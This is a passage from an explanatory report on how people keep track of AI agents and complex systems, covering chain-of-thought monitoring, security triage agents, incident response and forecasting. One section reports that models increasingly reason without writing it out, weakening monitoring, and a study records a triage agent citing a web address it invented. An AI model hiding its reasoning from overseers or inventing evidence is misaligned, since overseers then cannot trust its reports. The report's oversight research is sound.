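The two groups scored similarly on the main comprehension test, though Chou and colleagues found that the diagram group showed more understanding of how the parts related. That group also reported higher mental demand, lower effort and less trust in the agent. The groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. A second AI model drew the diagram from the code, so the diagram was less direct than the controllers' side view, and a mistake in its labels could also mislead a developer.

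### When a model doesn't write out its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe this text as a unique but imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity to look for signs that an AI system intends to misbehave. A supervisor can also read it to learn why an agent chose one experiment over another.

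A supervisor has some reason to believe a model's written reasoning over a summary produced afterwards. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing, the reasoning probably contains some of the steps that led to the answer. This reason weakens as models learn to solve harder problems without writing.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on tests of frontier models, the most capable available, before their release. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

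One test required models to solve mathematics problems without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems were.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to improvements in the underlying models. Models that predict text better, before any further training, are also better at reasoning without writing it down. If so, what models write will probably become a less complete record of their reasoning as they improve, even if nobody intends this.

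The mathematics test shows what a model can do without writing, not what it usually does. The researcher's agents may still write pages about every recipe. Choosing an experiment is also a different task from solving a competition problem, so she can't tell from the 40 minutes how much of a research decision an agent could make unseen.

She can still see which runs the agents launched and how each scored. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists actions, outputs and other available evidence among the things people can use to tell whether a system is working as intended, but it adds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. She can tell from the runs that the agents favour early cuts, but not whether they ever considered the full training run. If their written reasoning never mentions it, that is some evidence that they didn't consider it, but weaker evidence than it would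 be from a model that had to write down everything it worked out.

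## Security operations and software incidents: awareness spread over a team

The researcher can check her agents' stated reasons against a run log that nobody has tried to falsify. Security analysts also work from logs, but attackers try to leave no trace in them.

A security operations centre monitors an organisation's computers and networks for signs of a break-in. Detection software raises an alert when activity matches a rule, for example when someone logs in from an unfamiliar country. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) write in *CORTEX* that these centres face tens of thousands of alerts a day, few of which come from real attacks, and that the overload leads analysts to miss threats. The first analysts to see an alert triage it, which means they gather evidence, decide whether the alert is harmless and pass it on if it may not be.

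Suppose an analyst's screen shows an alert that someone logged in to an accountant's account at three in the morning. The analyst perceives the alert if she notices it. She comprehends it if she works out that a thief has the accountant's password and has moved from getting in to exploring, since the thief is now using the account to search for other machines. She projects if she expects the thief to go for the backup server next, because the account has access to it.

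### Why an attack is hard to score

An intruder can avoid detection by deleting records, using an employee's real password or doing nothing for a month, whereas a leak in a power plant may be hard to find but doesn't change in response to the operators' search.

A controller can also see on her radar which aircraft are close together, but distance on a network depends on who has permission to open what. A laptop may be one step away from a server in another country and have no route to the computer on the next desk. An analyst needs a current map of these permissions, which may change every day, to anticipate the next target.

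In a simulated control room, researchers can check operators' answers against the simulator's logs, but nobody has such a record for a live network. If an analyst closes an alert as harmless and nothing happens, she may have been right, or an intruder may still be inside. A probe such as "How many machines does the intruder control?" is therefore hard to score, because perhaps only the intruder knows the answer.

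Researchers can avoid this problem by staging the attack themselves. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method of injecting artificial attacks into the data that analysts monitor and checking which ones they report. In a test with two versions of a security centre, the odds of finding the harder of two attacks were about three times as high in the better-configured version (p = 0.03). But analysts there also filed more reports that matched neither attack. They may have worked faster, or they may have been more willing to report anything, in which case they would have found more attacks without understanding the situation better. SACRI, the control-room measure, has a separate score for response bias because of this problem.

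The method scores detection rather than the three levels of awareness. In a live centre, it also can't show that an unmatched report is wrong, because the analyst may have found a real attack that the experimenters didn't know about.

Recorded attacks could support more detailed probes. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) presents a test in which AI agents start from one alert and search a working log system of recorded activity that includes attacks labelled by the data's creators. Researchers could put human analysts in the same environment, freeze it, and ask which machine the intruder entered first and which one the intruder will enter next. The recording would supply both answers, but a recorded intruder can't react to the analyst.

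### Working with an AI triage agent

Analysts already use AI to help them comprehend alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study that followed 45 analysts for ten months as they sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The most common theme, at 31%, was understanding what a command did.

An agent that investigates the alert takes over much more of the work. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe the Companion, an agent they built for the security centre of a large university, where two of them worked as analysts. It searched the logs, looked up suspicious addresses and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It could not change any of the centre's systems, and analysts decided how to close each case, or "ticket". Six experienced analysts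 chose to use it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

The analysts kept at least part of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, but they kept the verdict on only 67% and the recommendation on 69%. The researchers' figures imply this breakdown of the verdicts:

| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as harmless | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
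| Harmless (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Fifteen of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as harmless came from the same rule, which detects a service that can make a private computer reachable from the internet. An intruder might use this service, but so do students who run their own devices. The analysts knew how common this was at their university, and none of the Companion's tools could provide that information. This local knowledge let them comprehend an alert that the Companion could only describe. It could also mislead them, because an intruder using the same service would look like a student.

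The first row is more worrying because the most serious mistake in triage is to dismiss a real attack, and the analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's harmless verdicts. All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so if the Companion and the analyst had both missed an attack, the study would have recorded it as agreement.

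Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much, because analysts changed verdicts and caught errors. In one case the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, which the analyst found out by asking where the address had come from. The researchers found no other invented evidence in their records of the Companion's searches, but this does not rule out attacks that the searches missed. Analysts sent the Companion a further message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. On 26 tickets they deleted its stated uncertainty before filing the report, so a colleague who read the report later would not know about the doubt.

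The analysts were reluctant to use the Companion until it showed them evidence they could check. They used it on three tickets in its first four weeks. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had looked up, and in the last four weeks of the study the analysts used it on almost half of the centre's tickets. Other changes, including a new report layout, may also have contributed to the increase.

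A screenshot shows that a lookup returned a result, but not that the result is relevant to the case. For example, one alert included a link to a known piece of malware solely to document what the rule was meant to catch. The Companion looked up the malware and reported it as though it were on the computer in question.

Analysts estimated that the Companion saved them between a third and a half of their time. One said this left more time to go into depth. Automation seems to have helped students understand the game with the boxes in the same way. The study did not measure whether analysts' understanding improved. The analysts had worked at the centre for at least six months, long enough to learn what was normal there by doing the work by hand. New analysts who used the Companion from their first day might never learn enough to correct it. The Companion ran on small models on the centre's own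 hardware, so a stronger agent would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still need information about what students at that university usually do.

### Seeing a service only through screens

Engineers who keep a website or trading system running face a similar problem without an adversary. When the service slows down or fails, they have to find out why and restore it, often while customers wait. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied how complex systems fail, described their work in ACM Queue in 2019. These engineers often built the system themselves, and they can inspect its code and running programs in more detail than people in any other field can inspect their own systems. But they can't see the service itself, so they infer what it is doing from dashboards, logs and the responses to commands they type.

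Cook calls these displays and controls the "line of representation". The engineers are above the line and the software is below it. Engineers use a mental model to connect what they see on the screen with what they believe the software is doing. The software changes too often for a model to be both complete and up to date, so each engineer knows only part of the system, and some of that knowledge is outdated.

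SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes three incidents that engineers discussed at a workshop in New York in March 2017. SNAFUcatchers included the companies Etsy, IBM and IEX and researchers from Ohio State University. In one incident, a normally reliable system of several servers took far too long to start. Even a simple command, such as listing the files on the main server, took minutes.

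The engineers found nothing unusual on the main server, the other servers or the internal network. They then rearranged the network so they could start the system through a backup server. This seemed to work at first, but the backup began to slow down too, and they started preparing for a major outage.

When they looked at the main server again, they noticed that Logstash, a program that received the server's log messages, was processing them only occasionally. The unprocessed messages had backed up and filled the server's buffer for outgoing data, so the server had trouble writing to its own log.

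This would not normally have mattered much, but the server also had a program that recorded every command the engineers typed, partly to help with incident reviews. Each command had to wait until this program stopped trying to write to the blocked log. When the engineers shut down Logstash, the system finished starting.

The engineers perceived the slow commands from the beginning but comprehended them only near the end, because it took them that long to consider that a program receiving the server's messages could hold up the server. If the fault had been in the main server alone, the backup should have kept working, so when it slowed down, their failed projection was useful evidence that they had misunderstood the problem.

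A fault can disable the tools engineers use to monitor a service as well as the service itself. In another of the incidents, several hundred machines automatically installed a version of the Apache web server that would not start. The engineers lost some of their monitoring tools, which also depended on Apache. The site stayed up because the updater was broken on a few machines, which kept the old version.

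SNAFUcatchers conclude that surprises usually result from flaws in people's mental models of the system. This is close to true by definition, since a surprise is an event that someone's model did not predict. The incidents are better evidence because they show which belief was wrong and what the engineers did because of it. However, the companies chose which incidents to present, and the engineers prevented a worse failure in all of them, so the incidents can't show how often such beliefs go uncorrected.

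### Shared and distributed awareness

An incident that starts with one or two engineers soon involves many more. Participants at the workshop described responders who took on roles that nobody had assigned, while colleagues who weren't needed kept out of the way. Bringing newcomers up to date and answering managers' questions took time, so a team has to decide who needs which information.

Shared awareness is the extent to which team members have the same understanding of the things they all need to know. Two engineers who are about to restart the same server each need to know what the other is doing, but perhaps only one of them needs the server's password. Saner (2009) argues that a measure of shared awareness must include both how accurate each person's knowledge is and how similar it is to other people's. A measure of similarity alone would give a perfect score to a team whose members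 all held the same false belief.

Distributed awareness is a property of the whole system of people and tools. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) defines it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". In the paper's example, a firefighter carries a gas meter into a building. The meter detects a dangerous level of gas, and the firefighter reads it and decides to leave. The commander outside never learns the reading, but sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, correctly concludes that the crew is in danger and changes the plan.

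In Stanton and colleagues' account, people and devices can hold different pieces of knowledge, and making everyone share everything may do harm by adding work and delay. Each person needs enough awareness for her own task and some idea of who knows the rest. Stanton and colleagues call the latter "meta-SA". It resembles knowing which log to open, which is part of an individual's awareness as measured by SPAM.

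Researchers applied the idea that awareness is spread over a team to the operations room of a British frigate, using observations in a simulator on land and an interview with an expert. They drew a network of 64 things the system needed information about, such as threats, weapons and radar, and marked which ones mattered in each phase of a mission. Twelve had at least five links to others. "Intent" was central to five of the seven phases, but "intelligence" was central only to planning.

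A designer could use such a network to decide which people need to talk to each other. But Stanton and colleagues describe it as the ideal collection of knowledge for a mission, so researchers would still need probes or records of conversations to find out whether anyone in the crew had that knowledge.

### Whether a team can know what no member knows

Stanton and colleagues claim that the system as a whole, rather than any individual, holds all the relevant knowledge. Endsley objected in 2015 that objects aren't aware of anything. In this view, a display is a source of awareness, but information on it that nobody has taken in is not awareness. Endsley also warned that treating awareness as a property of the system seems to imply that the necessary knowledge only has to exist somewhere in it. Defenders of the systems view reply that awareness emerges as people and tools work together, so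 looking for it in any one part is a mistake.

The accountant's stolen password gives a way to test these positions. Suppose three people at the company each know one fact:

- The security analyst knows that the accountant's account logged in from a new laptop at three in the morning.
- The office manager knows that the accountant is in hospital without a computer.
- The database engineer knows that, since yesterday, accountants' accounts have been able to open a copy of the customer records.

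None of these facts seems suspicious by itself. The accountant might be working late, an employee's hospital stay doesn't concern the security team, and the database change was routine. Together, the facts mean that a thief is using the account and could easily take the customer records next.

If the three people don't talk, the company has all the necessary facts, but nobody suspects a break-in. It would be strange to call the company aware of the attack, so Endsley's objection succeeds against the claim that a system is aware of whatever its parts know. But it doesn't defeat the whole theory, because Stanton and colleagues also say that distributed awareness requires communication, and by that standard the company isn't aware either.

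Now suppose the analyst calls the office manager and then the engineer. She learns that someone has stolen the account and can anticipate the next target. Both sides can agree that she is aware of the attack. The distributed view adds a useful question about how she became aware of it, namely whether she knew whom to call.

The disagreement is real when software combines the facts. Suppose a program compares logins with the staff absence calendar and blocks the absent accountant's account while everyone is asleep. The program would have left the account alone if the accountant had been at work, so the block wasn't luck. Stanton and colleagues could say that the system was aware of a suspicious login, while Endsley could say that a machine acted on information and nobody was aware of anything.

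Calling the program's response awareness makes no practical difference for that one login, but it matters if the thief has a second password. The program checks only for absent employees, so it would miss a login to the account of someone who is at work. An analyst who knew about the first theft would look for others, but she can't if the company treats the program's response as awareness and doesn't tell her.

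*State-of-Science*, which Stanton and Paul Salmon wrote with three other researchers, proposes, as a compromise, using individual, team or system models of awareness for different kinds of problem. In this case, a system model can help the company find the missing connection between the absence calendar and the security team. An individual model is better for deciding whether the analyst on duty understands enough to shut down the database.

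Researchers who want to measure the team's awareness should therefore ask about the conclusion as well as the separate facts. Before anyone makes a phone call, all three people would correctly answer a question about their own fact, but all three would probably say no, wrongly, if asked whether a thief was using the account. Researchers could also ask the analyst to name someone who would know where the accountant is tonight. If she can name the office manager, she can discover the theft with one phone call.

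## Whether a concept made for fast tasks fits slow research

A security analyst can usually spare a few minutes for a phone call, unlike the pilots at Strasbourg. A researcher has more time than either and can leave a puzzling result until later in the day. It is fair to ask whether a theory developed around fighter pilots and air traffic controllers has much to offer her.

### The argument against transfer

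The case that it has little to offer goes like this:

1. Situation awareness is a theory about situations that change quickly.
2. Quick change causes trouble because people have limited attention and working memory.
3. Researchers can stop, reread and consult their notes.
4. So these limits don't hold researchers back, and the theory doesn't apply to their work.

Situation awareness was developed mainly for fast tasks, but Endsley's definition requires only that the situation change, not that it change quickly. Studies of nuclear control rooms already use the concept, though a fault there can take hours to matter. One part of the theory does depend on speed. Endsley holds that people mostly recognise situations instead of reasoning about them, because sport, driving, flying and air traffic control leave almost no time for deliberation. People doing slow research have that time, so this part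 of the theory probably describes them less well.

The second premise overlooks that awareness can also fail because a person's mental model is wrong or the display omits something. Extra time doesn't necessarily fix either problem. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment could reread the agent's code while they worked, but in most of their failures they never ran a test that would have exposed the fault.

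Researchers can stop and reread, which is a real advantage over an air traffic controller, who can't ask the aircraft to wait. But the agents carry on while the researcher reads, unless she pauses them and leaves expensive machines idle. Notes also help only someone who knows what to look up, and a researcher who thinks the scores are fine has no reason to reread anything.

The argument that research is too slow for the concept succeeds only against the claim that a crowded working memory explains most of what researchers fail to understand. That claim is part of Endsley's explanation of why situation awareness fails. Her three levels only describe what a person knows, so they apply to slow work too. A researcher with a week to think can still be wrong about what her results mean or where they are leading.

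### What remains when the work is slow

The overnight search has most of the features that make awareness hard to maintain in a cockpit. The meaning of a score depends on the researcher's goal. The log doesn't show the most important fact, which is whether the high scores come from better recipes or from a quirk of the one-hour test. She also has to decide whether to start the full training run before she can see how it turns out.

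Some automated research is fast. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix, bake and scan powders through the night in search of better materials. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments, which the lab runs roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, everything stops and an alert goes to a sleeping graduate student, who logs in from bed and looks through the lab's cameras.

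A mistake in interpreting the results doesn't stop the robots. In 2023 a paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A correction followed about two years later, though the critics must have spotted the problem sooner. But even a few weeks is a long time for a mistake to go unnoticed in a laboratory that works this fast.

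### Three clocks

A task can be called "slow" because the system changes slowly, because the supervisor takes a long time to understand it, or because errors take a long time to appear. An air traffic controller's work is usually fast in all three ways. Aircraft move constantly, she understands a familiar pattern at a glance, and the effect of a bad instruction shows on the radar within minutes. The overnight search is much faster in some of these ways than in others.

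Suppose the agents run eight one-hour tests at a time from six in the evening to six in the morning, for a total of 96 tests a night. If the researcher needs ten minutes to read a log, see what the agents changed and compare the result with others, she needs 16 hours to review them all. In an eight-hour day with no other work she can review 48, so after five nights and five days she has 240 tests left to review.

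Now suppose she starts the full training run on the first morning, using the best recipe so far, and it takes three weeks. This recipe cuts the learning rate early, which keeps it ahead of her old one for most of that time. The old recipe catches up only when its own cut comes, near the end, so the fault stays hidden for about three weeks. If the agents search every night until then, they complete another 2,016 runs, all guided by the same misleading test.

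She could change the search in several ways, which affect different clocks:

| Change | Runs a night | Time to read them | Delay before the fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 16 hours | 3 weeks |
| The agents summarise each run, and she reads a summary in one minute | 96 | 1 hour 36 minutes | 3 weeks |
| Each test lasts six hours | 16 | 2 hours 40 minutes | Up to 3 weeks |
| She first compares the best recipe with her old one in a two-day trial | 96 | 16 hours | 2 days, if a trial of that length reveals it |

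The summaries let her keep up only with what the agents report. If the agents describe the early cut as an improvement, she will accept the mistake sooner. The two-day trial doesn't help her read anything, but it protects most directly against this fault.

She may not need to read everything. Reading ten runs chosen at random would take her 100 minutes. If a third of the runs share a fault, the chance that all ten are free of it is less than 2%. If only the winning run has the fault, a random sample of ten will miss it about nine times in ten, so she should also read the winner's log. The volume of output is a serious problem mainly when a fault is rare and she doesn't know where to look.

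When the system produces results faster than the supervisor can read them, her comprehension falls behind, and on Wednesday she may understand the search as it stood on Monday. A long delay before errors appear does more harm to projection. She has to predict the outcome because she can't wait for it, but she gets few chances to learn whether her predictions are any good, whereas a controller who projects badly will often find out the same day.

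### Simulations in which trouble builds slowly

If people needed only time to think, they should do well when a problem develops gradually. In *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, Dörner and Güss (2022) describe how people handled several computer simulations, including a slow one and a fast one.

In MORO, the slow task, participants act as development workers for a tribe of about 500 semi-nomads in the Sahel over 20 simulated years. They can ask about 45 quantities, such as rainfall or the number of cattle, and can drill wells, buy livestock or set up a hospital. The disasters, such as overgrazing and a falling water table, build up very slowly.

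One team paid for insecticide against the tsetse fly, which endangers the cattle. A year later the fly count had gone from about 30,000 to 30,500, so the team decided that spraying was useless and stopped. The spraying had been holding the flies back, and their numbers then rose, with catastrophic results for the herd. The team had read the figures correctly, but to understand them it needed to project what would have happened without the insecticide. The researcher could make the same mistake by banning a shortcut, seeing no change in the scores and lifting the ban.

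Another team immediately drilled deep wells and hired a company to spray. The herd grew, ate all the grass and destroyed vegetation that could not recover.

In the fast simulation, WINFIRE, participants direct fire engines and helicopters for about 15 minutes. Many began by saying they could wait because there was no fire yet, although a fire spreads while the engines are on their way. A MORO team reasoned similarly when it decided that the pasture was big enough because it fed the current herd, though the team had far more time to consider that the herd might grow.

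Some MORO groups spent 90 minutes of a three-hour session gathering information before making their first decision. Dörner and Güss count this as an error too, partly because the groups could learn some of what they needed to know only as the situation developed. Similarly, a researcher can't learn everything about a search by studying its log before she lets it run.

Dörner and Güss aimed to describe kinds of error and didn't count how often each occurred, so people may still make fewer of them when they have more time. They attribute many of the errors to people's wish to feel competent, a plausible explanation that they inferred from watching participants. Those participants were also new to the task, unlike a researcher who has trained models for years.

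### Delays people can see and delays they must infer

Brehmer and Nählinder, in *Achieving what cannot be done*, use a different fire-fighting simulation and distinguish three kinds of delay. "Time constants" are the time the units take to reach a fire and put it out. "Dead time" is the gap before an order has any effect. The third kind is delay in the units' reports. In earlier studies with this simulation, people coped with the time constants but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. This may be because they could watch a unit travel across the map but had to infer the other delays.

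The researcher can watch a training run progress, much as the participants watched a unit travel, but nothing on her screen shows that it will be another three weeks before she knows whether the recipe works.

Brehmer and Nählinder then tested whether people who coped with the visible delays had learned to predict them. Fires that started close to the base needed one unit, while distant fires needed four because they would have spread by the time help arrived. In the first experiment, ten students could move their units before a fire broke out. They sent an average of 3.2 units to the near fires and 4.2 to the distant ones, and lost the base in only 2 of 280 trials.

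In the second experiment, 40 students could not move their units until a fire started. In the first moments of a fire, they sent about as many units to near fires as to distant ones, and they lost the base in 84 of 800 trials. The better students sent more units to every fire, but were no better at telling which fires needed them. The experiments also differed in other ways, including how often the screen updated, so they can only be compared loosely.

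The students had apparently learned to send a lot of units quickly, a rule they could follow without a precise forecast. This is encouraging for supervisors, who can use rules too. A researcher who always runs a two-day trial before a full run doesn't have to foresee how tonight's search will go wrong. The trial wastes two days whenever the recipe is good, just as the students wasted units on small fires.

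A strong, quick response can make things worse when its effects are delayed. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) reports an experiment in which people managed a simulated economy where new capital, such as factories and machines, arrived only after a construction delay. The industry that produced the capital also needed it, so orders to expand that industry added to the demand it had to meet. Someone who keeps ordering until the shortage ends will go on receiving deliveries long afterwards. In a 1998 experiment by Moxnes, 74% of participants managing an unfished stock also overinvested, buying too many boats. The researcher would make a similar mistake if she gave her agents a new instruction every hour because the last one hadn't yet improved the scores.

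### Sensemaking

Research often involves working out what an odd result means, and some researchers use a different concept, sensemaking, for this effort to explain unclear events. In 2006, Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman defined it as "a motivated, continuous effort to understand connections" between things such as people, places and events, in order to anticipate where they are heading and act effectively. They use "situation awareness" for the knowledge a person gains and "sensemaking" for the process of gaining it, including the strategies people use and the obstacles they meet.

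In their account, people interpret data with a "frame", such as a story or a mental model. The data suggest a frame, and the frame determines which data seem relevant. When the two don't fit, people may look at the data again or revise the frame.

For the run that processed twice as much text as the others, the researcher's first frame is that the agents have found a good recipe, but this doesn't explain the extra text. She then suspects that they shrank the model, so she checks its size. If the size hasn't changed, she needs another frame, perhaps that the log counts some of the text twice, so she checks the code that writes the log.

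Endsley considers this kind of deliberate effort one of the processes by which people maintain situation awareness, but thinks they need it only occasionally because recognition is usually enough. She also describes sensemaking as a search for the reasons behind past events, and situation awareness as forward-looking.

The contrast between backward-looking sensemaking and forward-looking situation awareness seems overdrawn, since Klein, Moon and Hoffman include anticipation in their definition of sensemaking. The researcher investigates last hour's strange run partly to decide what the agents will do with the next one. It is more useful to treat sensemaking as a process and situation awareness as the resulting knowledge, because both concepts can then apply to the same evening. Research probably requires more sensemaking than flying does, because new results are less likely to match a pattern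 the researcher already knows.

Sensemaking can't replace situation awareness here, because it starts when someone realises that her current understanding is inadequate. The run with too much text might prompt that realisation, but a steadily rising score probably won't unless she already has some idea of how fast the score should rise in a legitimate search.

### Which measures still work

SAGAT's memory test suits a controller, who often has to act on what she remembers, but it is much less useful for a researcher who can consult her records. What the researcher knows before she opens the log still affects where she looks first, and experimenters could ask her directly where she would look. That would test her judgement about what to check rather than her memory of the display.

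Timed questions with the records open, as in SPAM, are still useful, but the answers take minutes or hours instead of seconds. Suppose experimenters ask at 11 p.m. whether the top scores are a fair guide to the full run. One researcher answers correctly after five minutes and another after an hour and a half. Both eventually understand the search, but eight more runs have finished by the time the second researcher answers. If she had to decide by midnight whether to stop the agents, her answer came too late. The time to a correct answer directly measures how long a supervisor takes to understand the search, and experimenters can compare it with the pace of the agents.

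Forecasts also remain useful, because logs contain only past results. Experimenters can score a prediction about the morning within hours, but they have to wait three weeks to score the prediction that matters most to the supervisor, whether the new recipe will beat the old one.

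## Testing projection by asking for predictions

Experimenters can check some forecasts about the overnight search within an hour, such as which runs the agents will launch next. They can check others within two days, such as how the winning recipe will do in a short trial against the old one. Either kind can test the researcher's projection (Level 3) if she writes down her forecasts beforehand.

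### A protocol for the overnight search

At eleven every night, the researcher reads the log for ten minutes and then records probabilities for the agents' next choice, the later value of a metric and the results of particular experiments. She can't change her answers afterwards, and the experimenters score each one when the outcome is known.

Like SAGAT's probes, the questions need answers that nobody can dispute. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* describes forecasts of whether repeated studies would give the same results. This was difficult to define because scientists disagree about what counts as reproducing a study, and each study contained several experiments. The forecasts therefore covered a single effect from each study, a difference in tumour growth between treated and untreated mice. For the overnight search, the question "Will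 the winner beat the old recipe?" likewise has to specify the length of the trial and the text used for scoring.

If the researcher stops the agents early, her forecasts for the morning can't be checked. Dropping those nights would bias the results, because they may be the ones on which she foresaw trouble. Experimenters could instead copy the search at eleven and let the copy run without her intervention. This takes computing time, and one copy shows only one way the night could have gone, but it also lets her make a second set of forecasts about what her intervention will achieve.

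### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that fall on the right side of 50%. A correct forecast of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

Calibration is how well a person's probabilities match what happens. About 80% of the events to which the researcher gives an 80% chance should occur. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, since even a perfectly calibrated person could easily see anywhere from 13 to 19 out of 20 such events occur. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If one run in ten beats the current best score, she can say "10%" for every run and be well calibrated without opening the log.

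The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to check weather forecasts, takes both the probabilities and the outcomes into account. For each forecast, the experimenters subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability and square the difference. They then average the results:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and wrong scores 1. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that the score reflects both calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. The score is also "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who thinks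 an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, if she says 70%, and 0.30 if she exaggerates and says 100%.

Her score needs something to compare it with. A base-rate forecaster knows nothing about tonight, only how often each kind of event happened on earlier nights:

| Question at eleven | Her forecast | Base rate | What happened | Her score | Base-rate score |
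|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will any of the next eight runs cut the learning rate earlier than every run so far? | 90% | 40% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Will the best score at six in the morning be at least 62.5? | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Will the run with larger batches beat the current best? | 60% | 10% | No | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Will the night's winner beat her old recipe in a two-day trial? | 20% | 30% | No | 0.04 | 0.09 |
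| Average | | | | 0.113 | 0.155 |

Both forecasters were on the right side of 50% three times out of four, but the researcher's Brier score was better, at about 27% lower. Her advantage on the agents' next choice was exactly as large as her loss on the run with larger batches. If she had said 90% for that run instead of 60%, her average score would have been 0.225, much worse than the base-rate forecaster's. One overconfident answer can reverse the result, so experimenters need forecasts from many nights. They also learn less from four forecasts from the same night than from four from different nights, because one mistaken belief about the search can spoil all the forecasts from that night.

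### Predicting which research idea works better

Even experts may struggle to forecast the results of AI experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and AI could tell which of two research ideas would perform better. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of bypassing a chatbot's safeguards, and wrote descriptions that left out the results. They counted an idea as better if it won on more of the tests in the paper.

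Their system combined a tool for finding related papers with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 before this training.

The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 challenging pairs. Five experts with a background in the topic judged each pair, and their majority verdict was right for 22 pairs (48.9%). The system was right for 29 (64.4%). Using only the best expert's verdicts on each topic would have given 27 right answers (60%), but Wen and colleagues identified those experts from their results on the same pairs, which inflates that score.

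A gap of seven pairs is too small to show precisely how much better the system was. The scoring was stricter for the system, though, because a pair counted as wrong if the system changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two ideas. The experts gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they knew they were close to guessing. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, so even an expert who reads a proposal carefully may do little better than chance at predicting whether it will work. Experimenters should not expect much more from a supervisor who has ten minutes for a whole night's proposals.

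Practice with known outcomes seems to help models a lot. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1% accuracy, while GPT-5, a far more capable model without that training, reached 61.1%. The researcher could get more practice of this kind by recording forecasts that she can check the next morning, although nobody has shown that people improve as much from it as models do.

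### Knowing which results are predictable

A forecaster who is often wrong can still be useful if she knows when she is likely to be right. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared how well people and models know this, using *SciPredict*, a set of 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Each question described the set-up and the measurements, and the answer was a choice between options, a number or a short explanation.

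The 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and experts in the relevant subfields answered about 20% correctly. These scores are very low, since guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would score about 10 to 13%.

The experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts answered about 5% of the questions correctly when they judged prediction infeasible and about 80% when they judged it very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% regardless of their ratings. The models did better on questions the experts had rated as feasible, so those questions were more predictable, but the models' own ratings did not identify them.

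Experts were right 80% of the time at the top rating, but their overall accuracy was no higher than 20%. If they got at least 5% right at every other rating, at most about a fifth of their answers can have been in the top group. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge their own limits better. But the result is encouraging for human supervisors, because a researcher who can't predict how a run will turn out may still be able to tell which of the agents' claims need checking.

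### Why a low score may not mean lost awareness

Some events are uncertain even for someone who knows everything that can be known at the time. If an event has a true probability p, the best expected Brier score is p(1 − p). For an event with an even chance, this is 0.25, which is also the score of someone who says "50%" because she has no idea.

Many research results are hard to predict, because people run experiments when they don't know the results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) make this point in *TasteVal*, a test of how well people and models choose AI experiments. Someone who can accurately predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment and can use the computing time for another. A supervisor who cancels all the runs with obvious results therefore has only hard predictions left to make. Her Brier score may be worse than that of a careless supervisor whose agents keep repeating experiments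 with predictable results.

Experimenters can estimate how much of the prediction error is unavoidable by repeating some of the runs. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and measured each error as a multiple of the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each experiment would match the previous score gave an average error of 0.61. The experimenters then repeated 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training, and calculated that even someone who knew the true average score of every experiment would have an error of at least 0.21. The models' error was about halfway between those two figures. By the same reasoning, if the researcher's error were close to the minimum, she could hardly have done better by paying more attention.

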